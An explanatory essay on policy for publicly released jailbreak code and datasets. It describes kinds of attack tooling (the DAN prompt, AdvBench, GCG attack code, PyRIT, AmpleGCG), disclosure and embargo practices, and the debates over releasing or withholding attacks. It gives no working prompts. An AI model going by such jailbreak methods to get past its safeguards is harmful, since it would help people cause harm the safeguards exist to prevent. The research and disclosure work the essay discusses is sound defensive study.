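# How AI safety policy treats publicly released jailbreak code and datasets

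## What is released, and whom the rules address

A jailbreak is an input, or a method of making inputs, that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. To keep models from assisting harm, developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous), restrict accounts and monitor use. Researchers and hobbyists look for ways around these safeguards, and many of them publish what they find. Material that lets others repeat a jailbreak is called attack tooling. Laws, official guidance, company policies and research customs treat it differently, and they conflict on what its publisher owes the developer of the attacked model and what that developer owes everyone else.

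*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if adding the same text to many different requests draws prohibited answers, and nonuniversal if it works for only one or a few. The distinction can matter a great deal. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026 over a reported jailbreak that the company described as narrow and nonuniversal.

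### Why models stay open to attack

Developers train a language model on examples rather than giving it a complete list of forbidden requests, and the model learns an approximate boundary between what to answer and what to refuse. CNAS traces the weakness to this boundary. Better examples make it more accurate, but no model generalizes perfectly from its training data, so the model still answers or refuses some requests wrongly. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, had earlier made a similar point, writing that data shapes a machine-learning model, unlike ordinary software, which follows a programmer's logic, and that the model's weak points are often hard to identify precisely yet easy to exploit. Kumari, in *Explained*, a November 2026 primer for Business Standard, adds that developers train the same model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and that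 these aims conflict. A developer can make the model more cautious, but this inconveniences legitimate users. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and acknowledged that harmless requests would sometimes trigger the safeguards.

The protection that remains depends mostly on how much work the developer has put into it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, records a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards the institute had examined. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability in one model, while another model took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The two models were released six months apart. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around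 half when they had ten attempts.

By January 2026, according to CNAS, testers had made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defenses and found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. In April, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The testing nonprofit FAR.AI tried only widely accessible jailbreaks for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Some systems resisted the families it tested, while others had numerous vulnerabilities, so a published prompt that fails against one company's model can still work against another's.

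### Five kinds of attack tooling

These materials have little in common beyond their use. Anyone writing a rule should look at what each kind gives the person who downloads it and what that person must still supply.

A single jailbreak prompt is ready to use and requires no skill or equipment. The best-known example is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which circulated in the early days of ChatGPT. According to CNAS, users could add it to almost any text to make the model answer questions it would otherwise have refused. A published prompt can stop working, because the developer can also read it and train or filter against it. On its scale of how widely a jailbreak has spread, CNAS ranks an openly published prompt higher than an openly published technique.

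A dataset of harmful requests contains questions but no method for getting a model to answer them. AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues released in 2023 with their paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, holds about 500 instructions that a well-defended model should refuse. Research teams that test different defenses on the same list can compare their results. A person who intends harm presumably already knows what to ask. Some datasets also include working jailbreak prompts or the harmful answers themselves, and a rule that covers all "datasets" applies to both kinds.

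Attack code lets its recipient produce new jailbreaks. The program that Zou and colleagues published alongside AdvBench automates the search for them, so blocking one does not block the next one it finds. The user still needs computing power, some skill and a model to work on.

Testing kits combine many attacks with software for running them and recording which ones succeed. In 2024, Microsoft released PyRIT, its kit for security teams, as open source. PyRIT adds breadth and convenience more than novelty, and it runs the same way whether a company is checking its own chatbot or a stranger is probing someone else's.

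Models trained to attack are the newest kind of release. AmpleGCG, which Liao and Sun of Ohio State University presented in 2024, is a language model that generates attack text. Because the expertise is in the model's parameters, its users need less of their own than users of attack code do. Developers of such systems have since turned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a technique a guest discusses in *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast episode.

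### Why release differs from discovery

A researcher can discover and announce a jailbreak without releasing anything others could use. The US Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, did this in November 2026. Its investigators tested four leading chatbots, all of which refused at first, and got past the safeguards of every one. The office published the finding but withheld its prompts, as Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* recounts.

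Once jailbreak code or data is public, no one can fully withdraw it, because a hosting site can delete a file but not the copies that visitors have already made. The attack may also work on models that its author never tried. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, observe that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones, and the CyberScoop episode describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that also worked on frontier systems. A researcher who tells only one company and waits for its fix before publishing may therefore leave several others exposed. For this reason, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, classes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than bugs of a single vendor.

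Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are an even harder case because their developer cannot recall or patch the copies. Delaying publication therefore does not give the developer time to fix copies already in circulation. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply remove trained refusals and switch off additional monitoring, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise cites research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled a model's safeguards. But the case against publishing is also weaker for these models, because a jailbreak prompt gives an attacker little if anyone can remove the refusals so easily.

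Capability gain, or uplift, is what a jailbreak lets an attacker do that existing tools and other models would not already allow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made this the most important element of a draft rating scheme in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* illustrates it with a model that helps someone take a website offline. Attackers can already buy that service, so the gain is zero unless the model does it better than the sellers do. The Forum adds that a score of zero does not make a jailbreak harmless.

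### Coordinated disclosure in software

Computer security had a similar argument decades ago. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet, and the response showed how few ways there were to share warnings and fixes. Communications of the ACM reports that the Computer Emergency Response Team opened at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on 14 November as a direct result. Its coordination center, CERT/CC, says in *Why We Wrote This Guide* that its work on vulnerability reports began that year.

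The practice that grew up there is coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay, called the embargo. In the procedure CERT/CC describes, the center checks a researcher's report and decides whether to take it on, then contacts the vendor and sets a publication date, typically 45 days after the first attempt at contact. During the embargo, the vendor develops a patch, with help if necessary, and where possible shares it privately with companies whose products depend on the faulty component. The vendor and the researcher see a draft of the advisory, the public notice that explains the flaw and the remedy, a week or two before everyone publishes.

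Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the center publishes a vulnerability after 45 days, even if the vendor has not responded or released a patch. It shortens the period when attackers are already exploiting the flaw and lengthens it when the repair requires a change to a technical standard. CERT/CC argues that a shorter deadline would not help, because large organizations already find 45 days hard to meet, and that indefinite silence would lead frustrated researchers to publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

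CERT/CC's policy on releasing vulnerability information to the public was a late compromise. CERT/CC issued it only in 2000, according to O'Reilly's *CERT’s Current Process*, and the practice was controversial. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* quotes Elias Levy of the security site SecurityFocus as calling exploits, the software counterpart of attack tooling, "the most contentious" issue in the debate. Critics thought that exploits taught attackers, but Levy thought that they were often the best way to explain a problem.

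### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A patch to an ordinary program usually removes a particular error, and engineers can check that it is gone. A developer fixes a jailbreak by retraining the model or adjusting a classifier, which only reduces the share of attempts that succeed. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports about a model's outputs to include how often the bad output appears across relevant prompts. If an embargo ends "when the flaw is fixed," someone has to choose the success rate that counts as fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that safeguards remain difficult to evaluate reliably, which makes that threshold harder to verify.

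CERT/CC ran into an extreme case of this when it issued a notice that every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard way of fitting a model to data, is vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead it. It was unclear whom to notify, because the inventors of the algorithm had deployed nothing and no one could list the products that relied on it. CERT/CC concluded that a process built around the vendor may not suit at least some flaws in AI systems.

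A statistical repair can still be quick. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change a classifier for all users at once, much as a website operator can update a site. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* and point to methods that use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

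Jailbreaks also differ from software vulnerabilities in whom they harm. A software vulnerability typically endangers the people who run the software, because an intruder can steal their data or take over their machines. With a jailbreak, the intruder is the user and the system keeps working. The danger is in what the model says or does for that user, which often harms people who have never used it. A jailbreak's severity depends on the answers it unlocks and whether the attacker could have found them elsewhere. In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the UK AI Security Institute welcomed public programs for reporting safeguard weaknesses, but they left open how to judge severity when nobody knows where the model is in use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

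### The parties and the rules that bind them

The researcher finds the jailbreak and decides what to release. The developer built the model and controls the repair unless the weights are open. A hosting site such as GitHub or Hugging Face stores the code or data and can take it down. A journal or conference can set conditions for accepting the paper. Governments legislate, advise, test models and sometimes receive reports. Longpre and Appel would add the suppliers of training data and the makers of applications, who may need to act on a flaw but not know it affects them.

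Their obligations depend on the kind of rule. Binding law applies regardless of consent, and courts or agencies enforce it. A voluntary code binds only those who adopt it. FAR.AI's minimal standard, for example, sets out the protection a developer should have against a designated list of readily accessible jailbreaks, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

Contracts bind people who have accepted their terms. Every user of a commercial model has accepted terms of service, and Longpre and Appel warn that broad readings of clauses against "reverse engineering" or automated data collection can deter research. Researchers who join a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report flaws under set terms, may also sign a nondisclosure agreement. A safe harbor, by contrast, is a promise or rule that good-faith research meeting stated conditions will not lead to legal action or account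 suspension.

Professional norms rest on reputation and habit. CERT/CC describes one in traditional computing, where most researchers now give a vendor some time before they publish. Following such a norm requires a way to reach the vendor, but Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36% of 264 vendors offered no disclosure channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that merely probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, so a researcher may follow the professional norm and still breach a contract.

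Within each layer, a rule may concern the tool, the person who publishes it or the developer of the model, and few documents cover all three. CERT/CC's policy gives the vendor time to respond and the right to have its own statement published. It recommends that the person reporting a flaw make a good-faith effort to work with the vendor first, but CERT/CC's procedure allows that person to publish independently at any time. The policy does not address whether anyone should release exploit code, and mentions working exploits only as something that disclosures often include.

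There are five competing views on how to fill such gaps for AI. Supporters of open publication argue that outsiders need the code and data to verify an attack and build defenses against it. Supporters of coordinated disclosure accept publication but want researchers to tell the developer first and observe an embargo. Others would share the strongest attacks only with vetted recipients, with no presumption of eventual public release. A fourth group places the main duty on developers, who it says should be held responsible for leaving a model open to jailbreaks that are already public. A fifth group wants legal limits on making or distributing the tools themselves.

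## The case for publishing attack code and datasets openly

Supporters of open publication argue that outsiders must be able to test a model's safeguards. A company or university team that proposes a defense usually reports the share of attacks it stopped. That share may be high because the defense is good or because the attacks were weak, and a reader who cannot run the attacks cannot tell which. Supporters add that secrecy hinders poorly funded defenders more than determined attackers, and that published attacks provide training material for better safeguards.

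### Why the finding alone is not enough

Researchers in this field have a poor record of judging their own defenses. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, write that loose evaluations have often held back a decade of work on attacks against machine learning, even on "toy" problems, and that the problem is now worse with large language models. Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, use several case studies to show that tests can easily make safeguards seem more durable than they are. Both papers are about evaluation rather than publication, but a weak evaluation usually comes to light only when someone else repeats it with a stronger attack, which requires access to the materials.

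*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) argues for releasing code. The argument comes from computer security, where a full public disclosure normally includes the code that other researchers and practitioners need. If a paper describes an attack but leaves out the code, attackers may well rebuild it before defenders do, because criminals and states have strong reasons to spend time on it, while defenders also have alerts to answer and systems to run. The paper adds that computer security largely rejected "security through obscurity" because secrets are hard to keep, create false confidence, and conflict with scientific openness.

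Lent and colleagues cite the security company Rapid7, which reported in 2022 that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. They take this as evidence of how far defenders lag and why defenders need help quickly, but it is just as good a reason to publish nothing until a fix exists.

At least one concrete success supports the training argument. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test for attacks and defenses, included a new way of training models to refuse. It reported the best resistance yet to GCG, the automated attack that Zou and colleagues had published seven months earlier. Because the reported gain is against GCG, it is much weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

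Independent testers need the attack code to check a defense, but the general public does not. Supporters' best reply is that most people who do this work are outsiders too. Lent and colleagues note that researchers in the field mostly have limited resources and no mandate from any organization to look for weaknesses, so they depend on what their peers share. Even so, the paper recommends open code only "where appropriate".

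### What the main releases contained

Zou and colleagues published their method, code and AdvBench questions in July 2023, writing that they "believe it to be proper to disclose this research in full". They argued that the techniques were easy to implement, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team would eventually find them. They judged the added harm to be small "for the time being" because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely.

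Before publication, the researchers notified the companies hosting the closed models they had attacked. They held back very little, although they chose example answers for the project's website that were vague enough to do little harm. They expected the exact strings shown there to stop working but doubted that anyone could fix the underlying weakness. Their statement does not give the length of the notice or mention any agreed delay. The researchers also wrote that the risks would grow as models began to act autonomously. By that reasoning, an author who releases something similar today has to reassess the harm rather than just cite the 2023 decision.

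HarmBench followed in February 2024 and evaluated 18 attack methods against 33 models. According to the paper, earlier tests were too narrow and too hard to compare with one another, so HarmBench provides a common framework in which anyone can test a new attack or defense on the same questions.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) published more material. Besides questions, its repository contains working jailbreak prompts, the models' answers, a verdict on each answer, the attack's settings and the number of queries it needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which describes the repository in detail, acknowledges that researchers had generally hesitated to release such material because it could be misused. The JailbreakBench team shared the prompts and results with leading AI companies before publishing them.

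The team gave three reasons for the release. Most attack code was already public, so malicious users could write such prompts anyway. Most of the information the prompts drew out was available through search engines. And developers could retrain their models on the prompts to make them more resistant.

The argument that such code already exists is somewhat circular, because each open release makes the next one easier to defend on the same grounds. The argument about search engines is stronger, but it depends on the questions. It amounts to a claim that the capability gain is close to zero, which the team made only for the limited set of behaviors in its benchmark. The claim would not hold for a model that can help users in ways that no search engine can.

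FAR.AI released a dataset that looks much more alarming than JailbreakBench but is probably less useful to an attacker. In *ClearHarm*, Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) published 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons on Hugging Face. They produced the list by asking Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for categories of request that a model should always refuse, and then for examples. In their announcement, they do not mention notifying developers in advance or withholding anything. There was arguably nobody to notify, since a list of questions exposes no flaw in any particular model.

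FAR.AI built ClearHarm because older datasets made attacks look better than they were. Many questions in those datasets have an innocent version, so an attack can reword a request until it is innocent, get an answer, and be counted as a successful jailbreak. In FAR.AI's internal tests, many attacks that seemed very effective on older datasets were much less helpful for extracting plainly harmful information. Shared data can therefore expose inflated claims about attacks as well as defenses.

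### Benchmarks that keep their attacks secret

By contrast, the industry consortium MLCommons withheld the attacks used in its jailbreak benchmark. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft of the benchmark, which compares the share of safe answers a model gives with and without an attack. Across 39 text systems, the attacks reduced safety scores by 19.81% on average. MLCommons published its method and the overall results, but not the names of the models or the papers from which it had taken the attacks. It described the attacks privately to the owners of the systems it had tested.

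The attacks were already widely known, so fear of misuse can explain only part of this secrecy. Goel and colleagues say that naming the source papers would compromise the benchmark's integrity. Presumably a developer who knows what is in the test can prepare a model for it without making the model generally safer. Over time, a public benchmark comes to measure how well models resist attacks that everyone has already seen. Supporters of openness have to take this objection seriously because they also argue from the need for good measurement.

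But when a benchmark's attacks are secret, readers have to trust whoever chose them, and MLCommons's results show how much that choice matters. The two most effective attacks lowered the overall safety score a great deal, while the weakest barely changed it. Goel and colleagues themselves conclude that the results depend critically on which attacks the benchmark includes.

*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, shows a third combination of disclosure choices. Its author withheld the successful prompts from the public, offered full materials to researchers on request, and notified none of the three companies whose models were involved. The stated reason was that the jailbreaks used widely known approaches and revealed no new technical vulnerability. Goel and colleagues also used known attacks but informed the owners.

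Withholding code may achieve less than it used to. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns published descriptions of jailbreaks into programs that run under a common test. The paper acknowledges that this could make attacks easier to reproduce at scale, and it calls for responsible release practices without specifying any. If software can rebuild an attack from a paper, publishing the method but withholding the code offers little protection. But this also weakens the argument for releasing code, because defenders can rebuild the attack too.

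### What conferences demand and what they reward

Conferences also influence what researchers release, because researchers need publications and a conference can reject a paper for releasing too little or for releasing something harmful. The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, has written rules on both.

For its 2026 edition, USENIX required every paper to include an ethics appendix. Authors had to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, describe the possible harms and what they had done about them, and separately justify doing the work and publishing it. The chairs could reject a paper without full review if the appendix was missing or inadequate.

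Authors also had to share their artifacts (the code, datasets and other material behind the paper) when they submitted the paper. They could withhold an artifact for stated reasons, such as stopping people from using an attack before defenses were deployed. USENIX's call for artifacts mentioned zero-day exploits, which target flaws that have no fix yet, as material authors might have ethical grounds to withhold. Anyone who withheld material without a satisfactory reason faced rejection. According to secartifacts' *Submission instructions*, authors who passed the availability check put an "Artifacts Available" badge on the paper, and those who failed it lost their acceptance.

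The 2027 rules, which apply to papers submitted from August 2026, give more weight to release. USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one, while the open science appendix remains compulsory. Acceptance still depends on publishing every submitted artifact that can be made public. Reviewers must still evaluate each paper's ethics, and the committee can reject a paper on those grounds.

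The exception for dangerous material has also changed. In 2026 it applied until defenses were deployed. Since fixes for jailbreaks are rarely complete, an author and a committee could easily disagree about whether that had happened. The 2027 call refers only to "adversarial risk" and sets no end point. Authors are also asked to let reviewers see such artifacts in confidence where possible, so a paper can get one independent check without public release. This meets part of the case for openness, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to test a new defense against the same attack a year later.

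The 2027 USENIX call allows coordinated disclosure but does not require it, and telling the developer is mostly optional. Authors may report vulnerabilities to vendors or the public while their paper is under anonymous review, and they may ask USENIX to hold an accepted paper until the symposium opens on 11 August 2027.

The 2026 revision of *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) compared that year's rules at six security conferences. USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS had provisions on coordinated disclosure that generally applied only to papers reporting a vulnerability. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS had none, and dealt with ethics in a sentence or two. Only USENIX and CCS mentioned the possible misuse of the research. All six reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds.

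A disclosure duty that applies only to vulnerabilities lets authors decide whether they have found one. ADVERSA jailbroke commercial models but concluded that there was nothing new to report. An author who reasons the same way could submit to any of the four conferences that mention coordinated disclosure without feeling obliged to contact a company.

Language technology conferences, where much of this research appears, have relied on more general principles. Lent and colleagues note that authors at the major venues must follow the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional society for computing, and that such a code cannot settle every case. By October 2025, according to Goel and colleagues, professional organizations in AI research had adopted restrictions based on coordinated disclosure, and authors who ignored them risked rejection or retraction.

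Conference incentives still favor releasing code. Authors who do so earn a badge and meet a condition of acceptance, while those who privately inform a developer get no comparable credit. Lent and colleagues point out that the established field of computer security does reward private reports, through bug bounties, public leaderboards and professional prestige.

### How often authors release code or notify developers

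Three counts are relevant here, although none covers both questions for jailbreak papers alone. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024, including 12 on jailbreaks. Nine of those 12 had a public code repository, compared with 44% of 382 other papers on jailbreaks and two related topics.

Ethical guidance was much rarer, with only 6% of the 31 benchmarks including it in the repository. Most of the papers discussed ethics, but people can download the files without reading the paper. Chu and colleagues describe one widely cited jailbreak benchmark whose repository contains hundreds of successful and highly harmful answers with no ethical guidance. They warn that such files, without notices or access controls, amount to open attack resources. Authors could add a notice in minutes without inconveniencing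 legitimate users, though it would hardly stop anyone determined to misuse the files.

Their study also complicates the claim that open release makes results verifiable. Testers got the example scripts to run for 68% of the benchmarks, but only 39% of the benchmarks had scripts that ran as published. The others that ran needed repairs first, commonly because of mismatched software versions or nonexistent file paths. Two laboratories that repair the same benchmark differently may unknowingly report results that are not comparable. Benchmarks with working code received more citations per day than those with no accessible code, but Chu and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. Citations also correlated with the prominence of a benchmark's best-known author.

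Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models, published between 2019 and 2024, and found none that explicitly declared coordinated disclosure. They found no usable code for 36% of the papers. Many of the papers attacked old models or ones that the researchers had trained themselves, which makes the lack of declarations less damning, but papers on newer commercial models did not declare it either. The count also excludes preprints, including the 2023 release by Zou and colleagues, who did inform the companies.

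Happe and Cito reviewed 54 papers from a neighboring field, AI agents that break into computer systems on their own. Nine of the papers reported deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, and none of those nine reported telling the model's provider. Their researchers used jailbreaks as a means to an end, which may be why they did not think to report them. Of the 54 papers, 21 released their code, six more printed the attack prompts without the full code, and four withheld the code or restricted access to it for security reasons.

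These counts include only what authors reported, and some may have contacted a company without mentioning it. Even allowing generously for that, releasing code appears to be common in this research and notifying developers uncommon.

### Rando's objection

The claimed benefits of open publication depend on the published attacks teaching something. Javier Rando of ETH Zurich doubts that most of them do. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Rando complains that jailbreaks have become "a new sort of ImageNet competition", a reference to the image-recognition contest in which teams competed for small gains in accuracy.

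He objects to papers that vary a known method slightly and report a success rate 5% higher. As evidence that such papers add little, he observes that researchers still measure robustness with the original GCG attack rather than its marginally better successors. He does not object to the early work, which showed first that trained refusals fail when someone manipulates the input, and then that attackers could automate the process and carry an attack from one model to another.

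Rando compares this with the history of buffer overflows, a software flaw that lets an intruder overwrite a program's memory. He writes that after one paper made the technique famous, researchers did not publish hundreds more that each showed another overflow. The influential work that followed found fundamentally different ways to exploit the flaw or built defenses against it. He thinks conferences should accept a jailbreak paper if it breaks a defense that people claim is robust, or if it explores a new kind of system. He would not accept a paper that only presents another fictional scenario that fools a chatbot. He would also turn down a small change that gets past a patch, because everyone knows that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

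Rando is writing about what deserves a researcher's time, not arguing for secrecy. But his argument shrinks the benefit that supporters can claim for releasing a routine attack paper, without reducing any risk. It also creates a difficulty for the JailbreakBench team and Zou and colleagues, who both defended publication partly on the ground that similar attacks were already public. If an attack gives attackers nothing new, it may not teach researchers much either, and the case for releasing it then rests on its use as a test or as training data.

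The ICLR Blogposts version of Rando's post includes replies from colleagues. Some said that incremental work draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would rather see those people explore more promising problems. Others said that authors are bad judges of their own papers, so reviewers should help decide which ones matter.

Another reply, which he does not list, is that a small variation that defeats last month's patch may be exactly what a developer, or a customer choosing between models, needs to know about, even if it has no scientific value. That is a good reason to report the variation and test for it, but a weaker reason to write a conference paper about it or publish the code.

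Colleagues also told Rando that systems are becoming harder to jailbreak. He accepts this but credits most of the improvement to commercial products with many hidden components, and says that every system has still been broken somehow. He adds that as products become more closed, outsiders find it harder to evaluate them and to tell whether anyone understands the problem better than before.

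## The case for telling developers before publishing

In 2023 Zou and colleagues told the companies about their attack and then published nearly all of it, without mentioning an agreed delay. Supporters of coordinated disclosure would add an embargo between the two steps, because a developer who first learns of a jailbreak on the day it is published has to fix the model while others are already trying the attack.

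Longpre, Klyman and 32 co-authors from universities, AI companies and security organizations set out the fullest plan in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They want AI to borrow three conventions from software security: people who test models would report the flaws they find, developers would run programs to receive those reports, and developers would promise the testers safe harbor. They deliberately define "flaw" broadly, to include biased or untrustworthy answers as well as jailbreaks.

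### What a researcher would have to do

The procedure starts before anyone attacks a model, when the developer publishes rules of engagement stating what testers may and may not do and promises not to take legal action unless there is evidence that someone broke them. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* forbids researchers from tricking the company's staff into helping them, demanding payment as a condition of disclosure or threatening to release a flaw irresponsibly. Anthropic refers people to that policy for technical flaws in its own computer systems. Rules for jailbreaks would also have to cover matters such as how much dangerous text a tester may draw out of a model to prove that an attack works.

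A researcher who finds a flaw then fills in a standard report. The version that Longpre and Appel describe identifies the system and the time of the test, explains the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the developer's policies that the flaw violates, and includes tags that help the recipient prioritize. It also states how often the bad output occurs, in line with Cattell and Ghosh's (2024) earlier argument that flaws in machine learning must meet a threshold of statistical validity.

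Organizers tried this kind of reporting at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that participants received documents stating the model's purpose and what was in scope, and submitted statistically valid reports through a dedicated platform. An independent panel settled disputes. The trial showed that outsiders can work this way when someone provides the scope, platform and panel, but a researcher who writes to a company unprompted usually has none of these.

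The next step is to notify every developer whose model the attack may affect. This is the hardest step for someone working alone, because companies often build another firm's model into their products without the public knowing. Longpre and Appel propose a new Disclosure Coordination Center that would take a single report and pass it to developers, data suppliers, hosting sites, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the center would also set the embargo and handle requests to extend it. They do not suggest a number of days for the embargo in their summary of the plan.

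Supporters of this approach differ on how much the public report should reveal once the embargo ends. In Longpre and Appel's version, the report includes instructions for reproducing the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work "at a high level" after a fix or a reasonable delay, but they think confidentiality terms may continue to cover full prompts and harmful answers. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's terms, even after a researcher had notified the developer, waited and published, other scientists would still have no attack to run against a new defense.

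### FLARE-AI and the search for a single form

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source website for reporting flaws, after comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run some of these systems, security coordinators such as CERT/CC run others, and the rest are databases of AI incidents. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025.

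They found five problems, the first being that people did not know where to send reports. Many AI researchers had never heard of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew of CERT/CC. It was also hard to learn what would happen to a report after it was submitted. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

The second problem was scope. Some systems accepted only incidents that had already happened, others accepted only vulnerabilities, and their categories did not match. The third problem was the information requested on the forms, which had anywhere from seven to 53 fields. Most systems asked only for the name of the model or left the details to an open text box. A report about "Claude" is of limited use to Anthropic if it omits the version and whether the user reached the model through the website, the API or another company's product.

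The fourth problem was that recipients rarely passed reports on. The FLARE-AI team found little evidence that developers shared them with competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms asked whether the reporter had already gone public or was about to, which anyone managing an embargo needs to know. The fifth problem was that few of the systems warned reporters that sexual images of children may be illegal to possess, even as evidence.

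Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in forms to report one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. Nobody pays researchers for this work, and they could post the flaw on social media in a minute instead.

FLARE-AI replaces the dozen forms with one. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead. Otherwise, it shows only the questions that fit the case, six of them compulsory. It then produces a file that the recipients' software can read, and suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should get it. The reporter makes the final choice, and by default the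 site keeps no copy. A reporter who wants an embargo has reason to check the suggested recipients carefully, because incident databases exist to make failures known.

If the reporter selects CERT/CC, the report enters VINCE, the center's case-management platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists from CERT/CC and a sister team for AI security incidents review it. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw an entry in CVE, the standard catalog of software vulnerabilities, and publish a note about it. Presumably CERT/CC's usual 45-day period then applies. The reporter still has to persuade the reviewers that a jailbreak belongs in their process, and the center's forms were made for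 software. On the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, reporters enter a product name and version number, and they can combine several vulnerabilities only if all of them affect the same product. A universal jailbreak often exploits a single weakness that many products share.

FLARE-AI's designers imagined reporters choosing among dozens of recipients. When the site launched on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it gave the reporter a list of names and a file to download. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called the project early-stage and noted that it depended on developers choosing to take part. Nobody has yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster repairs, which Longpre and colleagues list as future work.

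CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, scheduled its own reporting platform, VINCE-NT, to open on 17 September 2026, and it requires all reports to CISA to go through that platform from 17 November. CERT/CC keeps the older platform, VINCE, so a researcher who wants both organizations to act can no longer count on one submission to VINCE.

In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a company that tests AI systems with the public, warns that FLARE-AI's form may attract a flood of trivial reports because anyone can use it. She also says such a scheme needs credible, authoritative organizations behind it. The FLARE-AI team adds that gathering information about unfixed flaws creates a target for attackers. The site reduces this risk by having no central store, but each recipient still keeps its own copy.

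A bill in Congress might supply some of the authority. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), introduced on 18 June, would direct the standards agency NIST to run a voluntary program for reporting and tracking AI flaws. The office of Rep. Deborah Ross, the lead sponsor, presents the bill as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, which differs from giving outsiders a channel to report them. NIST would also develop norms on when to make flaws public, according to a summary by Quiver Quantitative. Developers could legally ignore the program because it would be voluntary.

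### Transluce's 60 days

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has turned the idea of telling developers before publishing into commitments with a deadline. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, divides its evaluators' findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws, and mostly reserves advance notice for security vulnerabilities.

To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must give malicious users meaningful help in causing harm soon, and it must have a specific, feasible technical fix. Most weaknesses in a model's safeguards do not qualify, but Transluce counts a small minority of severe ones that concern matters such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that work so broadly that people could use them for such purposes. It gives universal jailbreaks as an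 example.

Fixes for jailbreaks are rarely complete, so a strict reader could use the condition about a fix to exclude the attacks that Transluce names. For the category to work as intended, Transluce's evaluators probably have to count a classifier update as a fix.

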